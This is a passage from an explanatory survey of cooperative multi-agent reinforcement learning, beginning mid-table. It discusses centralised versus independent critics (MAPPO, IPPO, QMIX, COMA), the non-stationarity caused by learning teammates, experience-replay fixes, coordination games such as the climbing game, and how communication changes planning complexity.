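| StarCraft, large mixed army | 13.69 | 18.40 | 6.95 | 11.37 | 17.78 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 21.15 | 16.04 | 3.23 | 19.36 | 18.17 |
| Foraging, four agents on a large grid | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse, two robots | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 20.22 | 21.16 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 31.82 | 49.42 |

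Papoudakis and colleagues gave COMA, IPPO and MAPPO ten times as many training steps as the two Q-learning methods, which can reuse old experience in ways the other three cannot. The fairest comparison is therefore between IPPO and MAPPO. MAPPO's shared critic added little with two warehouse robots but raised the score by more than half with four. The researchers explain that four robots get stuck in the narrow passages unless they coordinate, while two rarely get stuck. Each robot sees only the cells around it, so a critic with access to the whole warehouse is more useful. In the foraging tasks, where agents could usually see everything, the shared critic made little difference.

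COMA did poorly on most tasks, even though it has the most explicit method of assigning credit. Papoudakis and colleagues found that its advantage estimates varied too much. The counterfactual formula needs accurate values for actions the agents did not take, which the critic has to learn from limited data. QMIX learned nothing in the warehouse, as in the experiments of Christianos and colleagues, because rewards were too rare for it to learn how to divide the team's value.

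In one very simple game, two agents each choose one of three actions, two risky and one safe. They receive 10 for either of two pairs of risky actions, a penalty for the other two risky pairs, 2 if both choose the safe action, and nothing otherwise. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine algorithms settled on the safe action and scored about 50 over 25 rounds, although 250 was possible. As in Boutilier's game, the risky actions earn less while the partner still chooses at random. With a penalty of 25, they average $(10+0-25)/3=-5$, against 2/3 for the safe action. A team reward gives agents the same goal, but they may still not find the best outcome.

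Yu and colleagues found even smaller differences between MAPPO and IPPO. Their median win rates were within four percentage points on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. The exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, which MAPPO won 93.8% of the time, IPPO 69.5% and QMIX 39.1%. The MAPPO figures are for a version whose critic received no redundant information. With that information included, MAPPO's win rate on one hard map fell from 84.4% to 63.3%, below IPPO's 82.8%, although results there varied widely between runs.

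The gap also grew with team size in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 out of a possible 25 and MAPPO averaged 23.89. With five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO averaged 23.04.

The choice between PPO and Q-learning could matter far more than the critic's input. In short soccer scenarios, each player observed the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO were the same method. With three attackers against one defender, PPO scored in 88% of attempts, while QMIX, a Q-learning method, scored in 8%.

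These experiments mostly tested what happens without a team-wide critic. Much of the rest of joint training stayed in place, so the results do not show that agents can do without it. Amato notes that standard versions of IPPO have all the agents share one network, so each agent's experience trains the others too. Yu and colleagues shared networks wherever the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions, and the scores in the table above also come from agents that shared networks. The agents also received a common reward and learned at the same time. When Papoudakis and colleagues gave agents separate networks, average scores fell in every group of tasks except the simple matrix games. The difference in the averages was not statistically significant, but it was largest where rewards were rare.

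Recent work has not settled whether a central critic is better. According to Amato's 2026 review, a central critic can adapt more easily when teammates change their policies, but it makes each agent's updates noisier because its estimates also vary with what the teammates see and do. A critic does best when someone has selected the relevant information for it by hand.

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant framework. It keeps QMIX's mixing network but changes the information each agent has before it chooses an action. For each agent, a network combines encodings of all the agents' observations, giving more weight to those that matter for that agent. On five tasks, SACHI matched or beat the best of twelve other methods. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gain to this selective weighting because the gain persisted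 when they compared networks of equal size.

The SACHI paper describes the method's execution as fully decentralised, but each agent computes its action values from encodings of its teammates' current observations, so it must receive that information somehow. By the definitions used here, SACHI's agents are jointly trained and also share information, so their success is not evidence about what teams can do without sharing information.

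### Leaving a key for a teammate

Credit assignment becomes harder when an agent cannot tell that a teammate has helped. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies this problem in a small task. Two agents move on a four-by-four grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 once both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent must open its door and then drop the key so that the second can use it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it, so leaving the key is a "hidden gift".

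Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including VDN, QMIX, COMA, MAPPO, IPPO and a plain policy-gradient method. Agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. MAPPO's agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. VDN's and QMIX's agents stopped dropping the key altogether, and either held on to it or avoided it. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

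A record of the agent's own last action made the task solvable. The agents' networks had memory, so this input let them connect a reward with having dropped the key earlier. With it, the plain policy-gradient agents learned to open both doors much more often than random agents did. The order of events mattered, since success fell almost to zero when Malenfant and Richards gave agents their last eight actions in shuffled order.

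In the standard model, the Dec-POMDP, an agent's history includes its own actions. Amato notes that many researchers leave them out, and that observations alone may not be enough for policies that choose at random. Agents in the basic version of the task therefore lacked information that a Dec-POMDP agent should have. The missing actions cannot fully explain the failure, because MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed when they received the last action. Malenfant and Richards suspect that PPO's clipping interferes when a partner's changing behaviour alters the rewards, but they did not establish the cause.

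The successful agents' performance still varied a great deal from one stretch of training to another. To reduce this variation, Malenfant and Richards added a correction to account for the partner's changing policy, which affects the collective reward. The version that worked best, self-correction, divides the part of the gradient that comes from the collective reward by the log-probability that the agent gave its own final action. The agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's, so it does not need access to the partner. Self-correction made success more consistent, but it works only if the agent can tell which part of its reward is collective.

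Malenfant and Richards call the successful agents decentralised, although the settings they list include a joint policy network with separate critics. The task also differs from a pure team problem because each agent has an individual reward as well as the collective one. Agents that received both rewards succeeded much more often than those that received only the collective reward, and agents that received only the individual reward never learned to open both doors. The individual reward helped by giving each agent a reason to learn how to use the key, since an agent could benefit from receiving the key only after it had learned to use it.

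## Why do learning teammates make the environment unstable, and what steadies it?

Malenfant and Richards needed a correction for a partner whose policy kept changing. Any agent that learns alongside other learners has the same problem, because its teammates are part of its environment and change it whenever they learn. This is called non-stationarity.

### The environment one agent faces

Suppose first that every agent sees the full state $s$. The world follows a fixed rule $P(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates take actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$. But an independent learner does not record its teammates' actions. The rule it experiences is an average, weighted by how often the teammates choose each combination of actions:

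$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

Its expected reward is the same kind of average:

$$r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)\,R(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

Both formulas contain the teammates' policies, $\pi_{-i}$. If those policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). If the teammates learn, both averages change, even though the world's own rule stays the same.

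For example, suppose two robots keep meeting at a narrow passage. A robot that goes receives +1 if its partner waits and −1 if its partner also goes. A robot that waits receives 0. If the partner goes with probability $p$, going is worth

$$(1-p)-p=1-2p$$

When the partner goes 20% of the time, going is worth 0.6, so it is the better choice. If the partner learns to go 70% of the time, going is worth −0.4 and waiting is better. The robot's best action has changed even though the passage is the same.

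The convergence proof for Q-learning therefore no longer applies. Each agent's changes also prompt the others to change. Suppose both robots start by waiting, and each then switches to the best reply to the other's last choice. Both go and collide, then both wait, then both go again, and they never settle. Kim and colleagues describe learning in a team as a chain of joint policies, each generating the experience that determines the next. The joint policy changes more slowly if agents gather more experience between updates.

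### When stored experience goes out of date

Deep Q-learning relies on a replay buffer of past experience, which can be badly out of date. Suppose the robot's buffer holds 1,000 attempts to go from when its partner went 20% of the time, and 1,000 from after the partner changed to 70%. The average reward in the buffer is 0.1, so the robot keeps going and loses 0.4 per attempt. Recent attempts would have to fill more than 60% of the buffer before the average turned negative.

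Some researchers responded by keeping only recent experience or by abandoning replay. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead labelled each stored step with information about the policies that produced it. Their first method stores the probability that the teammates had of taking the actions they took. When the agent later learns from that step, it multiplies the error by a weight:

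$$w=\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)}$$

In the passage example, an old round in which the partner waited gets a weight of $0.3/0.8=0.375$, and one in which it went gets $0.7/0.2=3.5$. The weighted average of the old rewards is $0.8\times0.375-0.2\times3.5=-0.4$, which is the correct current value.

But large weights make learning erratic, because a few steps dominate. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2. In the example, that cap would change the estimate from −0.4 to about −0.14. The weights are also only approximate when agents see only part of the state, since their teammates' hidden histories affect the averages.

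Their second method adds a "fingerprint" to the agent's input, a small label that shows when in training a step took place. An action's value would be stationary if the agent could take its teammates' policies as an input, but a neural network has too many parameters to be a practical input. The agent only needs to distinguish the policies in its buffer, which come from successive stages of one training run. Foerster and colleagues therefore used two numbers as the fingerprint, the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration.

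They tested both methods in StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. Agents without replay did worst in every setting, so even outdated experience was better than none. For networks without memory, the weights helped slightly, the fingerprint helped a lot, and using both was no better than using the fingerprint alone. Networks with memory gained less from either method, and gained nothing in the smaller battle. Agents with memory could already infer the stage of training from what they saw, since teammates that move at random are probably at an early stage.

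### Giving the critic everyone's actions

Another remedy is to record the teammates' actions, so that the agent no longer has to average over them. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, based MADDPG on this identity, which holds for any old policies $\pi$ and new policies $\pi'$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi'_1,\dots,\pi'_N)$$

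Once everyone's actions are known, what happens next doesn't depend on the policies that chose them. In the passage, an agent that goes while its partner waits gets a reward of +1 no matter how often the partner waits, so an old record of that round remains accurate.

MADDPG's critics therefore receive every agent's observations and actions. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents act, and a shared buffer stores all their observations, actions and rewards.
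2. For each step it samples from the buffer, the trainer runs slightly delayed copies of all the agents' current policies to find what they would do next, $a'_1,\dots,a'_N$.
3. It moves agent $i$'s critic toward the target $y_i=r_i+\gamma Q_i(\mathbf{x}',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)$, where $\mathbf{x}'$ contains the agents' next observations.
4. It adjusts agent $i$'s policy toward actions that the critic values more highly.

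The second step is necessary because the identity covers only one transition, and the long-run value of a situation depends on how all the agents behave afterwards. The correct values therefore change when the policies do. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes MADDPG's critics as dealing with a stationary environment, which is true of the transitions but not of these values.

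In one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a speaker saw the colour of a target landmark and had to direct a listener that saw three landmarks but did not know which was the target. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target 84% of the time. When several standard methods trained the two agents separately, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that these methods gave an inconsistent learning signal. For example, a speaker that named the right colour still lost reward if the listener went the wrong way.

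Computing the critics' targets requires the other agents' policies. When these are unavailable, each agent can estimate them from the actions it observes. The estimates were imperfect, but success rates in the speaker task were just as high as with the true policies. A harder limitation is that each critic's input grows with the number of agents. Researchers still use the method. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), for instance, uses it to train an agent that proposes mathematical statements alongside one that changes the data those statements must fit.

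### What a central critic leaves unsolved

A central critic can take the teammates' actions into account, but the policy it trains must still act without knowing them. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this removes much of the expected advantage. Once the critics have converged, a central critic and a local one give the policy the same update on average. The local critic's value is simply the central critic's value averaged over what the teammates may have seen and done:

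$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

Suppose again that the partner goes 20% of the time. A central critic rates going at +1 in 80% of updates and −1 in the other 20%, while a local critic rates it at 0.6 every time. Both average 0.6, but the central critic's ratings have a variance of 0.64 and the local critic's have none. With a central critic, the averaging over the partner's actions happens in the policy's updates, which makes them noisier.

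The equal averages also mean that a central critic may not lead agents to the best joint action, even if it has learned that action's value. Lyu and colleagues tested a game in which the best pair of actions earns 11 but some mismatched pairs lose 30. Teams with either kind of critic ended up earning 5, while a single controller that chose both actions earned 11.

The proof assumes that the critics have finished learning. Before that, central critics have an advantage because, unlike local critics, they do not have to average over actions they don't observe. Amato's review describes a trade-off in which central critics adapt more easily, while local ones give steadier updates.

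In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, central and local critics performed similarly on most tasks, and local critics were more reliable on several others. In one task, two agents faced two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. They could listen for unreliable clues before opening a door. Agents with a central critic learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening. This avoided a penalty of 100 for opening different doors, but it meant they found the treasure only by chance. Lyu and colleagues think the noisy updates made it too hard for the agents to coordinate a longer plan. The result also helps explain why independent PPO does well with only local critics.

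Many central critics are given the true state of the world but not the agents' histories. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can make policy updates biased, or wrong on average, as well as noisy. In the door task, the state includes where the tiger is but not whether the agents have listened. The critic therefore gives opening a door the same value whether an agent has heard several clues or none, although the agent is far more likely to choose correctly after several. They recommend critics that use both the state and the histories. They found few large differences in performance on most benchmarks, partly because agents in many of these tasks can observe enough that the bias doesn't matter.

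Two papers from October 2026 defend modified forms of the central critic. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) considers teams in which the learner controls only some of the agents. It proves that the learner's advantage estimates are unbiased whether or not the critic receives the other teammates' histories, and finds that including those histories generally helps. The critic's estimate serves as a baseline, so predicting the teammates' behavior more accurately can reduce noise in the advantage estimates.

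*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one critic twice, once with the full state and once with only the information an agent will have when it acts. If the two evaluations agree on whether an action did better or worse than expected, the agent learns from the local one. If they disagree, training brings back the full-state evaluation as a correction. This method performed best of seven in eight of nine test settings. The choice between the two evaluations mattered most in a firefighting task where agents and fires came and went.

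### Taking turns and moving slowly

Developers can also limit how much changes at once instead of giving agents more information. In the passage, if the first robot adapts while the second keeps waiting, the first learns to go. The second then learns to wait, and neither has a reason to change again.

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference with three agents that estimate an unknown number. The number comes from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent sees it with added noise of variance 0.5 and multiplies its reading by a factor $K_i$. The team wants the average of the three results to be as close to the number as possible. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives agent $i$'s best factor:

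$$K_i=2-\tfrac23\sum_{j\neq i}K_j$$

The best solution is for every agent to use $6/7$, or about 0.86. Suppose all three start at 0 and update together. Each moves to 2, then −0.67, 2.89 and −1.85. They all correct for the same error at once, so each overshoot is a third larger than the last. If they take turns instead, the first moves to 2, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.22. In the next round they move to 1.41, 0.91 and 0.45, and they keep approaching 0.86.

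Nekoei and colleagues proved that the team's performance always converges if agents take turns learning and each finds its best response while the others stay fixed. This is because no turn can make the result worse, and the reward has an upper limit. But the team may stop at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, even if two agents could improve it by changing together. Taking turns is also slow, since only one agent learns at a time.

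One compromise is to let one agent learn quickly while the others learn slowly, and to rotate the fast role. On 12 benchmark tasks, this raised independent PPO's average score from 0.534 to 0.599 and independent Q-learning's from 0.363 to 0.404, on a scale from 0 to 1. For PPO, the method closed between 16% and 58% of the gap to the best centrally trained method, depending on the type of task.

Some of this gain may come from having more settings to tune. When Nekoei and colleagues allowed each Q-learning method only 50 trials to find good settings, different learning speeds still did better on seven of ten tasks. The method also requires the agents to agree on the schedule before they start.

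All the agents can also learn at once if each policy changes only a little. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed how such limits control instability. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in the teammates' joint policy between updates, measured by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The transition probabilities each agent faces then shift by at most $2\ln 2\,\sqrt{\delta}$, so halving this bound requires cutting $\delta$ to a quarter. If $\delta$ is zero, the environment is stable but the teammates learn nothing.

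Dividing the permitted change equally among agents can work poorly. If two agents strongly affect each other and a third affects neither, equal limits are too loose for the pair and needlessly strict for the third. Li and colleagues train a network to set the limits instead.

The same problem occurs when developers train language-model agents that work from a shared conversation, because updating one agent changes the messages the others read. Developers can save time by recording one set of conversations and using it to update every agent in turn, but each update makes the recordings less representative of how the agents now behave. The second agent learns from data that is one update out of date, and the third from data that is two updates out of date. Summed over $n$ agents, the lag is $n(n-1)/2$ updates, or 45 for a team of ten.

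Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *TeamTR* that the resulting penalty in their performance guarantee grows with the square of the number of agents. If developers record new conversations after each update, the penalty grows only in proportion to that number. These are worst-case bounds, so a real team may lose much less. *SAT* (2026) also updates each agent as part of the partly updated team.

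*Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) alternates between training a planning agent and an agent that carries out the plans. It argues that the expected reward never falls, because each agent improves while the other stays fixed. The argument is like Nekoei and colleagues' proof, but it assumes that each round of training improves the agent. Xie and colleagues subtract an allowance from their guarantee for errors in estimating which changes help.

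Agents can also learn to anticipate each other's changes. Kim and colleagues' method adds two terms to the usual policy gradient. One accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning, and the other accounts for how that policy affects what the other agents learn. In their tests, agents trained this way adapted more efficiently to new partners and opponents that were also learning. But the training uses the other agents' policy parameters, or estimates of them.

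### What communication can fix

Teammates' messages can make an agent's environment more predictable, depending on what they contain. Suppose the robot's partner reports its position and battery level. The robot no longer has to guess them and can learn that a partner with a low battery usually goes first. But if the partner later learns to wait when its battery is low, the same report leads to a different action. Sharing observations reduces how much of the state is hidden but does not stop the teammates' policies from changing. Tan's hunters had this problem even when they shared everything they saw.

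A truthful message about the partner's next action removes more of the instability. If the partner announces "I will wait" and does so, going is worth +1 whether the partner waits in 80% of rounds or 30%. When it acts, the robot then has the same information as MADDPG's critic has during training. The message has to arrive before the robot chooses, and the partner must not change its plan afterwards. If both robots announce their plans at once and then revise them, they can return to the same cycle.

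Announcements can also become less reliable over time. If the partner keeps its promise to wait 90% of the time, going is worth 0.8 to the robot, but if the partner keeps it only 40% of the time, going is worth −0.2. The robot then has to track how often the partner keeps its promises instead of how often the partner goes. The meanings of messages can also drift while the agents are still learning them.

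A message can also describe a change of policy. If the partner reports that it now goes 70% of the time, the robot can put 0.7 into $1-2p$ and start waiting without first collecting bad results. Foerster and colleagues' fingerprint similarly uses two numbers to indicate how far everyone's training has progressed. With either kind of message, the robot must still learn how to respond to each reported policy, and what happens over many steps still depends on everyone's later choices.

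### Changes after training ends

After developers stop updating a team, learning no longer changes its members' behaviour, but an agent with a fixed policy may still act differently as its history changes. For example, a language-model agent might store a note that a colleague's last answer was wrong, and then check that colleague's work more often. The model's parameters are the same, but the colleague now faces different behaviour in what looks like the same situation. New instructions or a longer conversation can have the same effect.

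Upgrades and replacements change the policies themselves. If an operator replaces a partner that goes 20% of the time with one that goes 70% of the time, the value of going immediately falls from 0.6 to −0.4. During training, the robot would eventually have learned to wait. If its policy is fixed and it cannot tell that the partner is different, it will keep choosing to go and keep losing.

Joint training does not prevent this, since the agents learned to fit particular teammates and no longer have the central critic. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) notes that policies trained with MADDPG can fail when other agents change theirs. To make them more robust, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent several policies and chose one at random for each episode, so that the other agents had to cope with varied behavior. In competitive tests, these agents did better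 than agents with a single policy. The problem can be serious in cooperative teams, as tests with unfamiliar partners show.

Developers can also replace an agent more gradually. Xie and colleagues first train the new language-model agent on a sample of the team's conversations to respond much as the old one did, and then resume training the whole team. Their guarantee covers the later updates but not the replacement itself, which may still make the team worse.

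The number of agents can change too. In the firefighting task that Saleh Abadi and colleagues used, agents leave when they run out of fire suppressant, so the remaining agents face a different team even though no policy has changed. An operator could tell the other agents about a departure or an upgrade, much as a fingerprint identifies a stage of training. Agents with fixed policies could use this information only if they had learned how to respond to it during training.

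## Which joint policies can each kind of team reach?

A team's learning may settle on a poor joint policy. Separate agents can fail to reach a better one because an agent may not know what its teammate has seen or which of several good plans its teammate will follow.

Suppose two robots have to carry a table together through either the left or the right corridor. If a crate blocks the left corridor and only one robot has seen it, that robot can tell the other, and both can go right. If both know that the corridors are clear, neither has anything to report, but if each picks a corridor at random, they choose the same one only half the time.

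### Choosing among equally good plans

In 1996 Craig Boutilier described this problem with a model in which every agent sees the full state and all receive the same reward. A single planner could treat the team as one agent and compute the best joint action for each state. But when several joint actions tie for best, agents that each do this calculation correctly may choose different ones.

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) list three ways agents can coordinate: they can communicate, follow an imposed convention, or learn to coordinate by playing together repeatedly. A convention can be as simple as choosing whichever of the best plans comes first on a list that every agent has in the same order.

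They tested the learning remedy on a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and receive 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, joint policies that no agent can improve on by changing only its own actions. Independent Q-learners coordinated quickly and settled on each pair in about half the trials. As in the two-coin game, the common reward reinforced whichever choice gained a small early lead.

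If two pairs are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agents reach. But equilibria can differ in value, and learning can lead to a worse one.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's best-known example is the climbing game. Agent A chooses a column, agent B chooses a row, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
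| $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in learning, both agents explore at random. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, A's three actions are worth

$$a_0:\ \tfrac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.33\qquad a_1:\ \tfrac{-30+7+0}{3}=-7.67\qquad a_2:\ \tfrac{0+6+5}{3}=3.67$$

B's actions are worth −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. The best pair of actions gives a reward of 11, but each action in it looks bad because a mismatch can give −30. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) calls such an equilibrium "shadowed" because a safer joint action draws the learners away from it.

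Both agents therefore begin with their third actions, which together give a reward of 5. While A keeps choosing $a_2$, B learns that $b_1$ gives 6. Once B has switched, A learns that $a_1$ gives 7. Neither agent can then gain by changing its action alone, and Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners stayed at 7.

To see why they do not go on to 11, suppose A tries $a_0$ in a fraction $p$ of rounds and plays $a_1$ in the rest. The expected reward is then $41p-30$ if B plays $b_0$, $7-37p$ if B plays $b_1$, and 0 if B plays $b_2$. B's best action is therefore $b_1$ until $p$ reaches 19%, $b_2$ from there to 73%, and $b_0$ only above 73%. While B still plays $b_1$, the team gets −30 instead of 7 each time A tries $a_0$. An agent that learns from its average reward will stop trying $a_0$ long before $p$ reaches 73%.

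### What watching the partner changes

Claus and Boutilier also asked whether agents do better if they can see each other's actions. Their joint-action learners stored a separate value for every pair of actions and counted how often the partner had chosen each action. To decide what to do, such an agent computed

$$EV(a_i)=\sum_{a_j}Q(a_i,a_j)\,\Pr(a_j)$$

where $\Pr(a_j)$ is the share of past rounds in which the partner chose $a_j$.

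In the simple matching game, joint-action learners did somewhat better than independent learners after the same number of rounds. The difference was small because a joint-action learner learns a value for each pair of actions but chooses its own action by averaging those values over its partner's past choices. In the climbing game, it learns that the best pair gives a reward of 11. But if its partner has chosen each action equally often so far, it still rates $a_0$ at $(11-30+0)/3=-6.33$, the same average that an independent learner finds by experience.

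Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely converge to an equilibrium if the agents keep trying every action but explore less and less, and their learning rates shrink in the usual way. The theorem does not guarantee that they will reach the best equilibrium. Convergence can also be slow, because a joint-action learner with a long record of its partner's choices needs a lot of new evidence to change its estimate of what the partner will do.

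The extra information did help once the agents explored differently. In the penalty game described earlier, two pairs of risky actions give a reward of 10, mismatched risky actions bring a penalty, and the safe pair gives 2. With a penalty of 10, ordinary exploration sometimes led to the safe pair. Claus and Boutilier then had agents rate each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner matched it. This worked badly because the two agents could aim for different best pairs. When the agents multiplied that reward by the estimated chance that the partner would match, they reached a best pair every time.

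Independent learners, which do not know the value of each pair of actions, did much better with later algorithms than Claus and Boutilier had thought possible. Matignon and colleagues tuned several algorithms and ran each one 500 times on the climbing game. Ordinary independent Q-learning found the best pair in 16% of trials, while an optimistic version, distributed Q-learning, found it in all of them.

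In distributed Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate of an action when it receives a higher reward than before and ignores lower rewards, on the assumption that its partner caused them by exploring. It also keeps its current action until another one has a strictly higher estimate. When the agents first happen to play $a_0$ and $b_0$ together, both receive the reward of 11 and switch to those actions in the same round. The common reward coordinates them, although neither has observed the other's action.

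Optimism fails when the rewards themselves are random. Suppose the pair that pays 7 instead pays 14 half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent that keeps only its best result will value that pair at 14, more than the 11 it gets from the best pair. In a version of the game with one random reward of this kind, distributed Q-learning found the best pair in only 7% of trials. A method that also learns from low rewards, but more slowly than from high ones, found it in 82%. Another method, which tracks how often an action brings its highest reward, found it in every trial, but in 58% of trials when all the rewards were random.

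### When messages are free

When messages are free, instant and noiseless, agents do best to share every observation. An agent with all the observations can work out what messages any other scheme would have produced, and act as it would have acted on them.

The team is then equivalent to one planner, which makes its problem much easier to solve. Over a fixed number of steps, the worst-case difficulty falls from NEXP-complete (complete for nondeterministic exponential time) to PSPACE-complete, and it falls further if the shared observations reveal the full state.

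| What the observations reveal | Free messages | Costly messages, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents' observations together show the full state | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Part of the state stays hidden even then | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |

Exact algorithms can solve the P-complete cases in time polynomial in the size of the problem. That can still be impractical, because the number of states may be very large and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

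Sharing makes the problem easier even though it increases the number of joint policies. In the earlier example with two agents, two actions, two observations and five steps, each agent had 31 possible histories and the pair had $2^{62}$ deterministic joint policies. If the agents share everything, there are $1+4+16+64+256=341$ joint histories with four joint actions each, which makes $4^{341}=2^{682}$ joint policies. But a planner can now work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action for each history separately, so it has only $341\times4=1{,}364$ options to evaluate.

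A planner for silent agents has to consider their whole policies together instead of planning for each history separately. Each agent must choose the same action in every situation that looks the same to it, even if its partner has seen different things in each. Changing that action may help in one of those situations but do harm in another.

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) studied teams that lose some reward when they send messages. In one example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows only its own coordinates, and its moves sometimes fail. If they exchange coordinates, each knows the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that when the observations together reveal the state and every message reduces the reward by the same amount, no other language can give the team a higher reward than sending the latest observations.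 However, if sending one coordinate reduces the reward less than sending two, sending only one may be better.

If each message carries a penalty, the problem is again as hard in the worst case as it is without communication. The penalty may be so large that the best policy is to stay silent, so an algorithm that handles every possible penalty must also solve the problem without communication.

The most important assumption behind these results is that someone computes the joint plan and every agent follows it. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents can share information fully while they plan, before they act separately. In the table's first row, every agent sees everything, so messages about observations add nothing. Boutilier's agents fail to coordinate in this situation, but the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the planner has already broken any ties.

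Agents with separately formed policies have no such plan. Each could compute the plan, but they would need the same model of the environment and the same rule for breaking ties. Without these, they must tell each other what they intend to do. In the climbing game, sharing observations doesn't help, but the message "I will choose $a_0$" is enough if B believes it. Goldman and Zilberstein mention commitments and instructions as other possible kinds of message. In their theorem, these messages have no advantage over observations only because the agents already have a joint policy to follow.

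### What silent agents cannot do

A silent team can learn its plan during joint training, so it may play $a_0$ and $b_0$ reliably. But while acting, each agent chooses based only on its own history, so the agents' choices are independent given their histories.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. A silent team can earn 1 every time by always giving the same agent action 1 and the other agent action 2. It cannot choose at random between this assignment and its reverse. If each agent picks each action half the time, all four pairs are equally likely and the team earns only 0.5 on average.

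This restriction does not lower the best average reward a team can get in a fixed environment. A random mixture of plans earns the average of what those plans earn, so the best plan in the mixture does at least as well. The restriction matters when someone else responds to the team's behaviour. Suppose two guards can stop an intruder only if both are at the gate the intruder picks. If they always go to the left gate, an intruder who has watched them will use the right one. If each guard picks a gate independently, they can guarantee at most a one-in-four chance of stopping the intruder. If they follow a shared list of coin flips that the intruder has not seen, they succeed half the time. They can receive the list before their shift and need not communicate afterwards.

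Fu and colleagues point to other uses for a policy that covers several good plans, including exploration and adapting to human partners. They let agents choose in order, with each one seeing the choices made before it:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{o})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

When agents act in order and each sees the earlier agents' actions, their joint policy can represent any mixture of joint actions. In the XOR game, for example, the first agent can pick at random and the second can pick the opposite. In StarCraft and simulated football, this kind of policy produced behaviour that agents that did not communicate had not found. But each agent must wait for all the earlier actions before it acts, so the team needs a fast and reliable channel.

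### Rewards that QMIX cannot represent

Some training methods add their own restrictions. The condition in *QMIX* makes each agent rank its actions in the same order, whatever its teammates do.

The XOR game does not fit this condition, since each agent's best action depends on the other's. If QMIX gives agent 1's first action a higher value than its second, it cannot also give the highest value to the pair in which agent 1 takes its second action. If each agent's two actions have equal values, all four pairs get the same value. Fu and colleagues proved that every method of this type has this problem, including more flexible successors to QMIX. By contrast, they proved that policy-gradient learning with a separate policy for each agent can find an optimal solution to the game.

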